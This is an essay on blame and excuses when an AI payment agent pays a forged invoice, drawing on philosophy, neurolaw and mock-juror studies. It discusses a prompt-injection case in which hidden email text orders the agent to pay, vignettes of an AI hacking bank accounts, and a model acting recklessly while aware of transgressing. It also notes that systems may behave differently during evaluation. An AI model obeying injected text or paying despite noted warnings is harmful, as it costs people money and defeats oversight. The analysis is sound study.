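On this view, it matters how a cause produces an act. Philosophers call a person reasons-responsive if they can recognise good reasons and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Some causes produce behaviour by bypassing the person's reasons. Fileva and Tresan mention Kenneth Parks, who attacked his in-laws while sleepwalking and was acquitted. Ordinary deliberation is also a physical process, but it is how reasons affect what a person does.

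Bypassing does not explain every excuse, because people who are deceived or coerced can still respond to reasons. A deceived person responds sensibly to false information, and a person with a gun to their head has a very good reason to comply. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) propose a broader principle: people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A fair opportunity requires the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and a situation that gives the person a reasonable chance to use that ability. A severe mental illness can take away the ability and a gunman can take away the chance, but determinism alone does neither.

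Mr Puppet is still a difficult case for such theories. He was rational when he committed the murder, and nobody was deceiving or threatening him. If only his abilities and situation at the time count, he seems fully responsible, yet even Fileva and Tresan think he is not. Greene and Cohen discuss a similar case, in which one woman is good by nature and another has been brainwashed into having exactly the same psychology. The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes the stricter line, arguing that the two women are equally free. Greene and Cohen agree with him about the women but not about Mr Puppet. The disagreement is about whether the way a rational person acquired their character can excuse what they do.

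### What carries over to an AI agent

Everything an AI agent does is the output of a computation. If that were an excuse, every agent would be excused for everything it did. In the invented replays of the payment case, the agent paid in 62 of 100 runs. With a complete log, an investigator could explain all 100 runs equally well, down to the random numbers, so an explanation alone can't distinguish a blameless payment from a careless one.

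Specific excuses apply better to AI agents. Austin suggests that different excuses point to breakdowns in different parts of the "machinery" of action, such as receiving information, appreciating the situation, applying principles, planning, and controlling the execution. An agent's log may contain direct evidence about several of these, so an investigator can look for the breakdown and consider whether it would have excused a human clerk who paid the same invoice.

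A log can weaken an excuse as well as support one. A clerk who paid a perfectly forged invoice would have a good excuse. But the invoice in the payment case had a mismatch, and the agent noted it in its trace. A clerk who had written the same note and paid anyway could hardly claim ignorance. An assurance in the email that the supplier had changed banks might make the mistake more understandable, but a careful clerk would have phoned the supplier before sending 40,000 euros.

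Suppose the email also contained hidden text ordering the agent to pay at once. The agent could plausibly be compared to a clerk who mistakenly believed that the order came from the finance director, or to one who was hypnotised, so that the order bypassed their reasons altogether. Duress is a poor comparison because the text contains no threat.

A replay could help an investigator decide between deception and bypassing. The investigator could leave the hidden text in place and add a note from the finance director to the supplier's file, warning that the new account belongs to a fraudster.

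| Replays with the hidden text | Payments if the agent was deceived | Payments if its reasons were bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| No warning in the file | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Warning in the file | 4 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

In the middle column, the agent still takes account of a strong reason not to pay, while in the right-hand column the warning makes almost no difference. The investigator would also have to check whether the agent read the warning, because not reading it is different from reading it and paying anyway.

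This is a better test than asking the agent whether the text took control of it. Levy (2014), in *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?*, argues that neuroscience may provide evidence about people that is more reliable than their own reports. The courts Hart discusses were wary of pleas about lost self-control partly because they had to rely on defendants' own accounts. An investigator can test an AI agent directly for something similar to lost self-control, although even a sophisticated test may be open to several interpretations.

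A missing capacity is often easier to find. The agent may have had no tool for contacting suppliers, or the software may have dropped the rule about phoning them when it shortened the agent's input. Nobody would blame a clerk for failing to phone if the clerk had no phone and had never heard of the rule.

### Whose excuse it is

An excuse is an answer to blame, so an agent that cannot deserve blame does not need one. Morse writes, "Machines may cause harm, but they cannot do wrong." A lock that a burglar opens with a copied key needs no excuse either. If a company's lawyer argues that a fraudster deceived the agent, the deception matters only if it is relevant to what some person did. California has gone further and barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

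The fraudster deceived the agent but not the manager, who never saw the email. Whether the manager has an excuse depends on what they knew or should have known about the risk and what they could have done about it. A fact that would help excuse a clerk may therefore count against the manager.

| Fact in the log | For a human clerk who paid | For the manager who switched off approval |
|---|---|---|
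| The invoice was a forgery | An excuse, though weaker because of the mismatch | Little help, because approval would have been a chance to catch forgeries |
| Hidden text bypassed other reasons | A strong excuse, similar to hypnosis | An excuse only if the manager had no reason to expect such attacks |
| There was no tool for contacting suppliers | An excuse for not phoning them | A further criticism, if the manager had chosen the agent's tools |

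Ignorance is a poor excuse if it results from carelessness. The manager can hardly plead ignorance of the near-misses if reading them was part of the job, but has a much better excuse if the software sent them to a folder that nobody had mentioned to the manager. The evidence for either is likely to be in job descriptions, emails and the developer's manual, and knowing exactly how the model processed the invoice would not help.

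Explaining the mechanism can still support a deployer's excuse indirectly. Suppose an analysis showed that the developer had replaced the model without notice with a version that ignored payment holds, and that no test available to the company would have revealed the change. The manager's excuse would be ignorance, and the analysis would be evidence that the ignorance was reasonable.

The developer shaped everything the agent tends to do, much as the scientist designed Mr Puppet. Most people who hear that story will probably blame the scientist. The scientist wanted a murder, though, whereas the developer presumably didn't want its agent to pay fraudsters. The similarity gives a court a reason to look at what the developer knew and could have prevented, but it doesn't make every payment the developer's own act.

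A defendant who argues that a causal mechanism excuses an act must apply that argument to people as well as software. The causal chain in the log includes decisions by the manager and the fraudster, which also had causes in their brains, although nobody recorded them. A company can't consistently argue that a complete causal explanation clears everyone on its own side but leaves the fraudster guilty, because the only difference is in what somebody recorded. *Mechanical Choices* quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman's more consistent view: "Criminals should always be treated as incapable of having acted otherwise." Few defendants would want to argue this, because it would excuse the fraudster too.

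### Whether an agent could deserve blame

In Morse's account, a responsible agent can grasp good reasons and be guided by them, and Brink and Nelkin's conditions are similar. Neither set of conditions mentions neurons, so someone who accepts them could argue that a machine that met them would be as suitable a candidate for blame as a person. Morse writes that humans are the only creatures capable of acting fully for reasons "as far as we know", and new evidence could show otherwise.

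Some evidence already supports this. An agent that stops paying when it reads a warning about fraud is responding to at least one good reason. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos 5 is aware of transgressing when it acts recklessly, the model also has something in common with a person who knowingly does wrong.

The philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability, which Brink and Nelkin adopt, also allows a middle position. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects the quality of their will, but they are accountable for it only if they had a fair opportunity to act otherwise. A person with a serious mental illness may act with real malice and still not be accountable. One could similarly argue that an agent's persistent disregard for other people's money is attributable to the agent, as part of its character, without concluding that the agent deserves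 any sanction.

The strongest case against blaming agents comes from what blame involves. For Brink and Nelkin, blame typically includes both censure and sanction. Strawson connects it to a wider set of feelings, including guilt and a sense of obligation. A model can easily write an apology, but its reports about itself are so unreliable that the apology is poor evidence of remorse. It is also unclear what the company would be blaming, because the run that made the payment has ended and the same model may be working for thousands of other customers who have no complaint. And the company can change an agent's behaviour by altering its settings or asking the developer to retrain it, without persuading it that it did wrong.

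Strawson's remarks about children suggest that there may be no clear point at which someone becomes responsible. Parents begin to treat children as responsible before they fully are, and more of the blame becomes real as the children grow up. Artificial agents might also gradually develop the abilities that responsibility requires.

People already blame machines, but that does not settle whether the blame is justified. Greene and Cohen describe a film from the 1940s in which a large triangle chases a small circle. Viewers can't help seeing the triangle as trying to harm the circle, and some call it a bully. The mock juror who assigned 65 per cent of the fault to an AI may have been reacting in much the same way.

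If an agent could deserve blame, a forged invoice or hidden instructions might excuse it. Blaming the agent would not automatically make the manager less blameworthy. An employee who knowingly pays a fraudster and a manager who carelessly leaves payments unchecked can each deserve full blame for their own conduct, even though a court dividing the damages between them must make the shares add up to 100 per cent.

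## What explanations do to blame and punishment

Greene and Cohen predicted that people who can see the mechanism behind a crime will lose interest in punishment for its own sake. Researchers have tested part of this prediction by showing judges, students and members of the public evidence about an offender's brain or genes. Newer experiments measure whom people blame when an AI system causes harm, and whether that changes if the system explains itself.

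### Brain evidence and sentencing

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 US state trial judges to sentence an invented offender with a diagnosis of psychopathy. Every judge read psychiatric testimony about the diagnosis. Some also read that the offender had a low-activity version of the MAOA gene, which affects how the body breaks down serotonin and other chemical messengers. Judges who read only about the diagnosis gave an average sentence of 13.93 years. Those who also read about the biological cause gave an average of 12.83 years, about 13 months less.

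The evidence had a more obvious effect on the judges' reasoning. The share who listed mitigating factors rose from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent. But 86.7 per cent of the judges listed aggravating factors, so many must have listed both.

When the researchers reanalysed their data by gender, they found no effect on the female judges' sentences or opinions. Most American trial judges are men, so a modest effect among the women would have been hard to detect. Legal scholars have also criticised the design because the judges learned that treatment does not work for adult psychopaths. That information may have made them think more about danger and retribution than they would have in a real case.

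The effect on sentences may also depend on the country. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes how other researchers repeated the experiment with German judges. The genetic evidence led these judges to consider the offender less legally responsible but did not change the average prison sentence. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues gave 317 German law students a manslaughter case in which the offender's psychopathy came from a brain injury, came from the MAOA gene or had no stated biological cause. Students who read no neurobiological explanation rated the offender as more legally responsible, but neither the length of the sentence nor the type of custody differed significantly.

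*Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (Allen, Vold and colleagues, 2019) found a much larger effect among 330 American adults. The participants read about a man who had sexually assaulted a neighbour, and recommended a prison term. They then learned that neurologists had found a large tumour in a part of his brain that controls impulses, that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, or that he had no mental health problems. They revised the prison term and decided how long he should be kept in hospital against his will afterwards, with a maximum of four years for each. The average prison term was 0.95 years with the tumour, 1.65 years with the psychological diagnosis and 2.49 years for the healthy man.

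A tumour is an abnormality, though, whereas Greene and Cohen's prediction also covers offenders with healthy brains.

Blakey and Kremsmayer's *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* is closer to that situation. Their 759 participants sentenced a man who had attacked his neighbour with a hammer in a fit of rage. Some read that he was normally impulsive and others that he normally controlled himself. The testimony attributed this either to the man or to his brain. Participants who read the brain version considered him less responsible for having an impulsive character. But they did not blame him less for the attack, think he had less choice, or recommend a lighter punishment. They were also more inclined to think he "really wanted" to do it. This fits Morse's view that a cause alone doesn't excuse, and suggests many people already share it.

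One result supports Greene and Cohen more directly. According to Allen and colleagues, Shariff and colleagues found that people who had read general information about the neural basis of human behaviour recommended shorter prison sentences in mock cases. That information applied to everybody, so it couldn't have shown that a particular offender was abnormal.

Technical detail can also make an explanation seem better than it is. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) describes experiments by Weisberg and colleagues in which people without training in neuroscience read good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Adding irrelevant information about the brain made the bad explanations more satisfying. Larger studies did not confirm early evidence that brain images were especially persuasive. A similar problem could arise with AI agents if an expert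 adds a diagram of the model's activations to a weak account of the payment case, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Less blame, more danger

Lawyers call brain evidence a double-edged sword because it can make an offender seem both less blameworthy and more dangerous. A man who cannot control his impulses may deserve less punishment for his last crime, but he also seems more likely to commit another.

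An explanation of an offence can have opposing effects on punishment that cancel out. Blakey and Kremsmayer describe experiments in which Cheung and Heine compared genetic and environmental explanations of a violent response to provocation. People who read the genetic explanation thought the offender had less conscious control, which predicted shorter sentences, but they were also more likely to expect him to reoffend, which predicted longer ones. In two of the three studies, the average sentence did not change. A study that measures only sentence length could therefore miss both effects.

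Explanations that seem sympathetic can also lead to harsher punishment. In another experiment that Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues describe, participants who learned that an offender had suffered abuse as a child imposed longer sentences.

The genetic evidence left the German judges' prison sentences unchanged, but they responded to danger by committing offenders to a psychiatric hospital more often. When the prosecution presented the evidence, 23 per cent of the judges ordered this, compared with 6 per cent without it.

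Allen and colleagues observed both reactions in one experiment. Participants recommended less time in prison but more time in hospital when the man had a tumour than when he had a psychological diagnosis. Fear of him explained little of this. Participants' views of what he deserved, perhaps including medical care that society owed him, explained the results better. Some participants may have seen the longer hospital stay more as help than as punishment.

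The effect of an explanation on punishment also depends on what people think prison is for. Perricone, Baskin-Sommers and Ahn (2022), in *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing*, asked 784 people to assume a particular purpose for prison and to recommend a sentence before and after reading brain evidence. Those who assumed that prison was mainly for retribution significantly reduced their sentences. This makes sense because evidence that reduces blame removes a reason for retribution but does not make the public safer.

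With an AI agent, the two reactions need not conflict. If an expert shows that the payment agent has a built-in tendency to ignore mismatched bank details, people may blame the agent less and still want the company to switch it off. Switching it off raises none of the moral problems of detaining a blameless person. But the same evidence would make the developer look worse for selling it, and perhaps the company for letting it make payments without approval.

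### Brain evidence in real trials

Real trials give less support to the idea that brain evidence is a double-edged sword. Aono and colleagues summarise a review of 553 American criminal cases from 1992 to 2012 by the legal scholar Deborah Denno, who calls the idea a myth. Two thirds of the cases had begun as death penalty cases. The defence almost always introduced the brain evidence to reduce the penalty, and the prosecution used it to argue for a harsher one in only 7 per cent of cases.

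In 53 per cent of these cases, the defendant later argued that a lawyer had been ineffective, and about 28 per cent of those claims succeeded. All but one of the successful claims rested on the lawyer's inadequate use of neuroscience. In California, by comparison, 4 per cent of all claims of ineffective assistance succeeded over a ten-year period. Defendants with brain evidence may have had stronger cases to begin with, but the success rate suggests that courts take such evidence seriously.

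*An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing* similarly found that brain evidence served mostly as mitigation when it contributed to a sentence, which it did in fewer than half of the cases examined in New South Wales, Australia. The paper adds that the risk to the offender may come later. If untreated brain damage makes a prisoner likely to reoffend, a court may order continued detention after the sentence ends, which would not appear in sentencing figures.

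These reviews are better evidence of how lawyers use brain evidence than of what effect it has. A defence lawyer who expects a scan to frighten the jury can leave it out. The cases are also unusual because, as Aono and colleagues point out, only a small share of prosecutions reach an appeal court and produce a written opinion. Lawyers would probably find it harder to leave out a decision log, because the opposing party will often want to see it too.

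### When an AI system explains its decision

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application was rejected by a company's AI system. One group read no explanation. A second group read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

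The explanation about experience did not significantly change any of the three ratings. The sexist explanation increased the blame on the developer and Systemy, but not on the AI.

The second experiment had 406 participants and a more serious outcome. A hospital's AI system classified Taylor, who had symptoms of a heart attack, as non-critical. She waited eight hours and then either received medication or died. Again, a simple explanation did not significantly change blame compared with no explanation. Blame on the developer depended most on whether the explanation was discriminatory, while blame on the hospital depended most on whether the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may blame each party for what it controls, since a developer influences how the system decides and a hospital chooses whether to use it on patients.

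The AI received slightly more blame when the patient died, but people's general attitude to machines mattered more. Participants who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their rating of the AI blamed the AI less. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change how autonomous the system seemed, but failed. They concluded from participants' written answers that people who think a machine can deserve blame tend to blame it as much as the other parties, while others hardly blame it.

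In an early robot study that Lima and colleagues cite, by contrast, people blamed a robot's users less when the robot explained why it had made a mistake. The results may be compatible if explanations change blame mainly by revealing something about who was at fault. An explanation of a robot's mistake might show that its user had done nothing to cause it, whereas "Taylor lacked experience" doesn't show that anyone acted wrongly.

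In the payment case, a trace containing only "the invoice matched an open order" would give nobody a new reason for blame. A trace showing that the agent noted the wrong account number and paid anyway might increase blame on the developer and the company, as the sexist explanation did. The analogy is imperfect because people may react more strongly to discrimination than to carelessness with bank details, and because the explanations in the experiments were single sentences that everyone could understand.

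### Who gets the blame when an agent acts

Lima and colleagues' systems made a single decision. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied an AI that acts in several steps. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the blame on each from 0 to 100. The average rating was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown.

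The researchers then varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, and in some versions made the AI give the orders.

| What happened | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank, and he did | 87.1 | 57.3 |
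| The AI told Brown to make money, and he chose to hack the bank | 93.9 | 25.9 |

People put most of the blame on the AI only when it had chosen the crime. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. A human who chose to hack the bank received more blame than an AI that made the same choice, 93.9 compared with 73.7.

The payment case is closest to the second row, because the company asked the agent to pay legitimate invoices and it chose to pay a suspicious one. That comparison would favour the manager, but the manager had removed a safeguard, while Brown had only made a vague request.

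Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had failed to test the system properly. When the AI had chosen the means, Brown's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4. His blame fell even though this version gave a new reason to criticize him, because he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping and the developer expected users to watch it. The AI's ratings did not change significantly, and the developer's blame rating was 82.2. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, adding the developer did not significantly change either of his ratings.

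The last of these experiments comes closest to testing what a log might do. The story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown made the same request as before, but his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2 and his causal rating from 50.9 to 25.0. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could have rated both components highly without lowering Brown's ratings. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the parts they hear about.

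A log of the fraudulent payment would list many more parts, including the email search, the supplier database, the memory and the payment tool. If people reacted in the same way, the detail would make the manager seem less important, which would support the worry that a long causal chain dilutes human responsibility. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers compared groups from separate studies who had read somewhat different stories. Dividing up the AI also had almost no effect when Brown had ordered the crime, so clear evidence of human wrongdoing may protect against dilution.

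Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence that such details about people's conduct matter to jurors. Their mock jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to prevent it, and then divided up the fault. The researchers compared pairs of parties that had both contributed unintentionally. After the jurors had learned that the AI could not bear fault, the party with more of these obligations and capacities received at least as large a share in 84.0 per cent of pairs, compared with the 57.6 per cent that randomly shuffling the shares would have produced.

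A log and its settings can help answer such questions by showing who received a warning and who could have stopped the payment. But two jurors who agree on those answers may still assign different percentages. When one juror gave identical answers for two parties, the two shares that juror assigned were within 10 points in only 37.3 per cent of pairs. Answering the questions first may also have made the jurors more consistent than a real jury would be.

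In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions a human supervisor could choose from also affected how responsible people rated the supervisor and the AI system. Ratings did not differ significantly between two, four and six options, so what seems to matter is whether the supervisor had more than one. A record of an approval screen should therefore show which buttons the reviewer had, as well as which one the reviewer pressed.

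### When the record contains a warning

In medical malpractice experiments, an AI's output can serve as a recorded warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but the information about AI varied.

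| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A correct warning therefore made the radiologist look considerably worse. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people think AI is almost perfect, and that they become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn how often the AI is wrong.

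In a later study by some of the same researchers, mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist for the same wrong diagnosis when the record showed the extra care of a second reading. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on 282 mock jurors who read that an AI had flagged a brain scan as abnormal and that the radiologist had wrongly disagreed. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of the duty of care if the radiologist had examined the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had examined it both before and after.

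These results are unfavorable to a deployer whose agent recorded a correct warning. They would apply most directly to an employee who read the line about the bank details and approved the payment anyway. The manager in the payment case never saw the line, and the medical experiments did not include a radiologist who never opened the AI's report. Jurors might blame someone who never read the AI's warning either less or more than someone who overruled it.

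Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Their own randomised trial examined legal systems in which court-appointed experts decide such questions instead of jurors.

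If this pattern holds, records could encourage people to defer to AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the system, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Baird says patients then experience anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests. An employee who approves payments could face a similar incentive if the log records every disagreement with the agent.

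### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after an event, to think it was more predictable than it was. Records can encourage this bias because they preserve the clue that turned out to matter. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes hindsight bias as a major influence on whether people think a radiologist should have noticed an abnormality. It quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and even lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. This is a practitioner's observation, not an experimental result, but it could plausibly apply to a line in a log.

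Suppose the payment agent noted mismatched bank details on 400 invoices in the past year, and only four of them were fraudulent. A juror who starts from the missing 40,000 euros and works backwards will see a clear warning followed by a loss. A manager who read such a note before the loss would have known only that about 1 in 100 of the invoices with that note were fraudulent.

An expert could correct for this by showing the court how often the same note appeared on harmless invoices. The radiology experiment suggests that jurors take error rates into account. This would not necessarily clear the company, though. On an invoice for 40,000 euros, a 1 per cent chance of fraud means an expected loss of 400 euros, much more than a call to the supplier would cost.

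### Slow motion

The playback speed of video evidence may also affect how deliberate an act appears. Caruso and colleagues found in 2016 that people who watched a violent act in slow motion saw more intent in it than people who watched it at normal speed. They attributed this to viewers feeling that the offender had more time to think.

Research on slow-motion video in football has produced mixed results. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees who watched slow-motion clips were more likely to choose a more severe sanction, such as a red card instead of a yellow one, and the effect was clear for high-impact tackles. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, published in 2020, reports no significant difference in how much intent elite officials saw in slow motion and at normal speed. It suggests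 that slow motion may even help officials distinguish moderate offences from severe ones. It leaves open whether untrained viewers, who include most jurors, would be equally resistant to the effect of slow motion.

Calculating how long the filmed event really lasted is simple. *Time and video speed perception* gives the formula:

original duration = clip duration × speed factor

An eight-second clip played at a quarter of normal speed shows an event that took two seconds. Viewers may not work this out, and recent studies have found that slow motion affects their estimates of the original duration.

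Reading a log could have a similar effect. An agent might write 300 words of reasoning in a few seconds, but a juror reading 240 words a minute would need 75 seconds to read them. The juror could easily imagine that the agent, or somebody supervising it, had that long to reconsider. Timestamps would show how much time had passed, but jurors might not take them into account any more than viewers take into account the speed of a clip. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used video of people and nobody seems to have tested the effect with text.

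### The missing experiment

No experiment in the recent preprints on AI and blame appears to have given judges or jurors a full log of an agent's run. Participants in the studies above read vignettes, which are short stories written by researchers. Vignettes let researchers change one fact at a time and study disputes that rarely reach a public verdict, such as malpractice claims, most of which settle. But vignettes differ from logs in several ways that make it risky to apply the results to logs.

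A complete log can take hours to read. An agent's run of 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, which would take a juror more than five hours at 240 words a minute. In practice, lawyers and experts would select extracts and explain them. The company's lawyer might show every step the agent took, while the opposing lawyer might show only the approval setting and the three near-misses. Their selections could affect blame more than the existence of the log does.

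Vignettes also present their facts as certain. Carro and Lagnado's participants were told that the AI had "decided, autonomously" to hack the bank, and Lima and colleagues' participants had no reason to doubt the system's explanation. In a trial, experts might disagree about whether a reasoning trace gave the real reason, or about which step caused the loss. Jurors who hear them disagree might ignore the trace and focus on the people involved.

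The decisions in these studies also differ from those made in court. In most of the studies, participants answered alone, and nobody gained or lost anything as a result. A jury discusses the case before reaching a verdict, and in many countries a judge would decide a commercial dispute like the payment case without a jury. Carro and Lagnado note that their participants came only from the UK and the US. This is a reason for caution, because judges in Germany and the US reacted differently to much the same testimony in the experiments on brain evidence.

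A better experiment would separate the effect of a detailed explanation from the effect of incriminating facts. Researchers could prepare a short summary of the payment case, extracts from its log, and the same extracts with an expert's explanation. They would write each with and without the unread near-misses, then give each of the six versions to a different group. If the extracts reduced blame on the manager among groups that knew the same facts about the manager's conduct, the detail itself would be the cause. If blame changed only when the near-misses were included, the facts would matter more than the form of the explanation.

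Such an experiment would need a large sample. For a comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

participants per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. A study that follows the rule has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. A medium-sized effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, about as many as in several of the AI studies above. A small effect of 0.2 requires 400 per group, or 2,400 for all six groups. Researchers could recruit 2,400 members of the public but would struggle to recruit that many judges.

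## Using a log to show intent and knowledge

Participants in the bank-hacking experiments were told as fact that the AI had chosen the crime. In a real case, a lawyer would have to prove this from the agent's behaviour and its log. The lawyer would also want to prove what the company knew, but much of that evidence may be outside the log.

### A legal definition of intention

Some conduct is unlawful only because of the intention behind it. Competition law, for example, often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business. Courts in common-law countries have often left "intention" undefined and relied on jurors to understand it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, quote a more precise definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person intends an outcome if:

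1. they want the outcome;
2. they believe that their action might bring it about; and
3. they act because of that belief.

Duff also proposed a test of failure. People intend those effects without which they would regard their action as a failure.

In the payment case, the agent intended to send money to the new account, because the payment would have failed if the bank had rejected that account number. But it did not intend the fraudster to have the money, because it would have completed its task if the 40,000 euros had reached the real supplier instead. A clerk deceived by the same email would have had the same intentions.

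Ashton and Franklin argue that even a system that cannot plan may meet Duff's conditions. They discuss agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, without a model of the world. The reward takes the place of a desire, and training makes an action more likely because of what it brought about. They concede that this may stretch the word "belief", since such an agent cannot predict what its actions will do. They suggest that the agent may have intentions only when considered together with the environment where it learned. If so, the log of one run would not be enough to establish its intentions.

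The reasoning trace of an agent that pays invoices may not contain the real reason for a payment, even though it records plans and expectations that look like direct evidence of belief. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer intention from behaviour alone.

### Measuring intention from behaviour

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what an agent did with what it could have done. They calculate the probability P that the agent's behaviour leads to an event such as a collision, and the highest and lowest probabilities, Pmax and Pmin, that any reasonable alternative behaviour would produce.

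scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

A quotient of 1 means the agent did as much as it could to bring about the event, and 0 means it did as little as it could. If the scope is small, the agent had little influence, so its behaviour is weak evidence for or against intention. For a whole run, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence. When the scope was at least 0.5, the researchers treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

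They tried the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing. The road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. The accident itself gave a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, too low for a conclusion. They then varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view. Adding 20 such variations gave a quotient of 0.84 and a scope of 0.50, which under the method was evidence that the car had meant to hit the pedestrian. They also compared this car with two others.

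| Car | Runs analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original car | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| A second car | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| A third car | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

In the original accident, the three cars were almost impossible to tell apart. Even a perfect log of one harmful run may therefore contain very little evidence of intention, so an investigator may need to see how the agent behaves when circumstances change. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents this method as a way to determine responsibility after an accident.

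In the payment case, an agent that paid every invoice would send the money to the forged account with a probability of 1. One that phoned suppliers about every new account would almost never do so. The actual agent paid in 62 of the 100 invented replays:

(0.62 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.62

This falls in the undecided range. But the agent that paid every invoice would score 1, although it would be indiscriminate rather than dishonest, because the quotient measures how far behaviour favours an event and doesn't distinguish a goal from a side effect. To tell these apart, an investigator could add a variation in which the supplier's file lists both accounts as valid. An agent that wanted the fraudster to have the money would keep choosing the forged one.

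Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the agent believes, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. Their method also needs an accurate model of the agent's surroundings, which is easier to build for a road crossing than for a company's inbox.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring the whole system instead of a particular act. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five characteristics: purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time, and coherence. The average places the system at one of five levels. They estimate that a hypothetical agent that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, the second-highest level.

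Suppose the payment agent scored 4 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 2 for self-initiated action, 2 for persistence and 3 for coherence. The average would be 2.4, a moderate level at which Chiappetta and Mahari recommend approval checkpoints, restricted tools and structured logging. That score would make it harder for a company to defend having switched off approval, though it wouldn't show what the agent meant by the payment. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal and warn that systems might behave differently during evaluation.

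### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, companies might escape it by using software. The law already has two ways to handle cases where a person's intentions can't be known. It can treat people as if they had a particular intention. For example, someone who knows that an injury is practically certain is treated as having intended it. Or it can ignore their actual intentions and compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

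Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would also require the people who design, maintain and use the program to behave reasonably. Nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI.

Their main argument is about why the law considers people's mental states at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats understood that the statements were threatening, partly so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. A developer might object that the people who would have to pay do have liberty and could become too cautious, but under this proposal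 they would generally be liable only for unreasonable conduct.

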